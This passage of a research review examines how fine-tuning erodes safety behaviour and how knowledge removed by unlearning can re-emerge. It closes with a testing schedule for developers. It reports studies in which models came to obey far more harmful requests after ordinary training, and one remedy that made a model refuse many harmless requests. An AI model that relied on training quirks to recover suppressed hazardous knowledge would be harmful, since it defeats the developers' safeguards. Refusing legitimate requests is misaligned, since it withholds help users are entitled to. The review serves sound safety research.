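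Ung and colleagues suggest that the shape of the loss surface explains part of this. Two of the three safety tasks had sharper minima than the ability tasks, so the same change in the weights would raise their loss more. The third, a dialogue task, had a flatter minimum and degraded much less.

Order still matters when a model is trained on three tasks in a row. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on programming, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. The share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B obeyed rose from 5.8% to between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending on the order. Training on science questions first raised the share to only 10.4%, but when they came last, the final share averaged 47.7%. A later task could also lower the share. In one sequence, Mistral-7B obeyed 72.9% of harmful requests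 after the second task and 57.9% after the third, still above its original 52.1%.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado prevented this with replay, mixing 500 examples of refusals and of helpful answers to harmless requests into each task. On average over three task orders, Mistral then obeyed only 1% of harmful requests, but it also refused 66% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, up from 13%. Penalising changes to the original model's output scores on the same examples avoided most of these refusals, but it also left most of the original harmful compliance in place, as expected of a method that preserves the model's earlier behaviour.

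Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* that further training can make models forget unsafe material more than other material. They took models already trained on safe examples and fine-tuned them on a mixture of unsafe examples, safe examples and ordinary tasks. They then trained the models on safe examples again. LLaMA-7B forgot the biased, toxic or harmful examples much more than the ordinary tasks. The difference grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model, which had 334 million weights.

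These findings are more consistent than they seem. In both studies, later training damaged something the model had learned in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues' last round taught the opposite of the unsafe examples, so its gradients should have conflicted directly with the gradients from those examples. When the safe examples dealt with a different kind of harm, the model forgot the unsafe examples no faster than the ordinary tasks. What a model forgets first therefore depends on when it learned the material, what the next data require and how sharply the loss on the old material curves, not on whether people consider the material safe.

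Neither study settles what happens to dangerous knowledge from pretraining. That knowledge may have appeared in many documents and contexts, whereas the behaviours in these studies came from a few thousand examples. Deeb and Roger found that facts learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Zhao and colleagues' safe examples also have no obvious counterpart here, since the opposite of a fact about a pathogen would be a falsehood about it, and false biology did not give O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models any convincing extra protection. Ung and colleagues' result is the more worrying of the two for an unlearned model, because suppression is also learned in a short round of training and could be lost in the same way.

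### Letting unused abilities wear away

Unlearning requires a forget set, so it can only target hazards that somebody has identified. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed passive forgetting, in which a developer would train a model only on the narrow range of material its task requires and let its other abilities degrade. A customer-service model that had lost all its virology knowledge could not help with a pathogen, and nobody would need to list the dangerous parts of virology first. Continual learning methods, which are designed to prevent catastrophic forgetting, might be adapted to encourage it for this purpose.

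However, narrow training is unlikely to push out unrelated knowledge. Its gradients may hardly overlap with those for virology, and the model usually has room for the new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a model with 8 billion weights can hold 16 to 32 billion bits. If a company fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens and the model stores 3 bits from each, that takes up 30 million bits, or less than 0.2% of its capacity.

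Abilities that disappear from a model's answers may still be in its weights, as Zheng and colleagues found with invented biographies and Zhou with single facts. In their longest experiment, Zhao and colleagues alternated 2,000 steps on data that included biased examples with 2,000 steps of safety training. Each round of safety training removed the bias, and the next exposure to the biased examples brought it back immediately. Over several rounds, the model became more biased than it had been the first time. The model was being retaught the bias rather than trained on harmless data, but how quickly the bias returned suggests that the safety training had left much of the earlier learning in place.

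Passive forgetting is more likely to work if the developer also discards the old weights. A small student model that starts from random weights and learns only to copy a larger model's outputs on customer-service text would have little chance to learn virology. This follows from the distillation results of Lee and colleagues, although their teacher model had already undergone unlearning and they used broad text. A very long run of narrow training might also overwrite the knowledge in a small model with no spare capacity. Ordinary fine-tuning meets neither condition, and any training that did weaken a model's knowledge of virology would probably weaken useful knowledge as well.

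### Unlearning more than once

Developers who find new hazards, or receive requests to delete personal data, may have to remove knowledge from the same model repeatedly. Each new removal can undo an earlier one. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, removed three classes of image from a classifier in each of three rounds. With a method based on gradient ascent, accuracy on the first three classes was 16% after the first round but 69% after the second, which targeted different classes. With another method, accuracy on the first three classes rose from 1% to 16%. Classifiers retrained from scratch stayed at zero. *CATA* (2026) describes the same problem as knowledge re-emergence. In *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), one method tended to make GPT-2, an early language model, relearn text removed in an earlier step.

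A small rebound can be misleading, because when a method removes little to begin with, little can return. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) measured how closely image generators could still reproduce deleted pictures. The method with the smallest average rebound over 50 deletions had a similarity score of 0.61 straight after each deletion and 0.68 at the end. Another method rebounded more, from 0.36 to 0.48, but its generator still reproduced the pictures less closely.

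Repeated unlearning also damages the model's general ability. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that, at the same level of forgetting, a series of removals reduced general ability more than carrying out each one separately. One cause is that requests overlap. Ten documents on one subject share many common words, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of those words once for each document.

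In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested up to 300 unlearning requests in a row on models with up to 14 billion weights. Llama 3 8B, unlearned with plain gradient ascent, ended at 24.4% on MMLU, about the score for guessing. Their own method skips text that repeats earlier requests, uses gentler losses on text that affects the model strongly, and changes only a quarter of the layers for each request. With this method, the model ended at 65.6%, against 66.0% for a reference model that had never seen the forget set. The method also resisted recovery comparatively well when they trained the model on retained or unrelated data, or stored its weights at lower precision. They did not try retraining the models on the removed text, and the models had learned all of that text in fine-tuning.

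A remedy from continual learning can protect earlier removals more directly. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, record the main directions of the activations that each forget set produces in each layer. They then remove those directions from every later update, so that a change ΔW to a layer's weights satisfies

ΔW x = 0

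for any protected activation x. Suppose an earlier forget set produces the activation (1, 0), and the next request would change a neuron's weights by (0.3, 0.5). That would alter the neuron's response to the old material by 0.3. The projected change is (0, 0.5), which leaves the response as it was. The developer stores only the directions and can delete the dangerous text.

Belieni and colleagues tested series of five unlearning requests, including one about real people whom a model with 3 billion weights had learned about in pretraining. On TOFU, the general usefulness score of a model with 1 billion weights fell from 0.60 to 0.16 with gradient ascent. With the projection added, the score fell only to 0.46, but the model also forgot less. The protection is approximate and may miss paraphrases of the removed text, and each request leaves fewer directions in which the model can still learn.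 A company could in principle apply the same projection to its ordinary updates, but Belieni and colleagues did not test this or relearning.

The ranking of methods is far from settled. In Belieni and colleagues' tests, a model treated with the method from *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation* was almost useless after five requests, but in the tests in *FIT to Forget*, a model treated with the same method scored 62.2% on MMLU after 300. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), an addition to SimNPO reduced the loss of retained knowledge over four requests from 37% to 3%, but the unlearning became weaker with each request.

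*SoK* describes avoiding the problem by unlearning the entire forget set afresh each time. A developer could keep a private copy of the model from before unlearning, apply every ordinary update to that copy, and unlearn everything as the last step before release. No training would then follow the unlearning, and damage from successive removals would not build up. However, the developer would have to repeat the work each time and guard both the private copy and the forget set, since both contain the dangerous knowledge. The result would still need a new test every time, because the private copy's training history changes with each update.

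### Testing after every update

A sound testing schedule starts before the first release. The developer fixes the questions, the settings for re-teaching and the scores that would block a release, and runs all the tests on the original model, the unlearned one and, if possible, a reference model that was never trained on the dangerous material. The questions should include both multiple choice and free answers. They should also cover neighbouring subjects and general knowledge, so that a model whose wider knowledge has been repaired isn't mistaken for one that has recovered dangerous facts.

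The quick tests should then follow every change to the weights, including further unlearning and conversion to lower precision. Testing only at the end of a series of updates is not enough, because the versions in between may be in use, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that they can be worse than the last one.

After each update, the model's score should be compared with its score straight after unlearning as well as with the previous version's. Suppose a model scores about 25% on the 868 harder WMDP biology questions. The standard error of that score is about 1.5 points, so a one-point rise after an update would pass unnoticed. Ten such rises would bring the score to 35%, which is well outside the range of chance compared with the original 25%.

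Questions alone can't reveal savings, so the developer should also run the held-out-facts test on a copy of the model after any large update and whenever the quick scores rise. Over several runs, the developer should compare how much training the copy needs with how much was needed at the first release. If removal has weakened, the developer can return to the previous version or repeat the unlearning, starting from the private copy.

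For an open-weight model, the developer has to run such tests before release, because other people will make the later updates. Five different updates can come in 120 orders, so the developer could try only a sample, preferably with the update on harmless biology early in some orders and late in others.

No developer is known to follow such a schedule for unlearned knowledge. Some may run parts of it privately, but none has published a series of results that would let outsiders judge whether the removal lasted through a model's updates.
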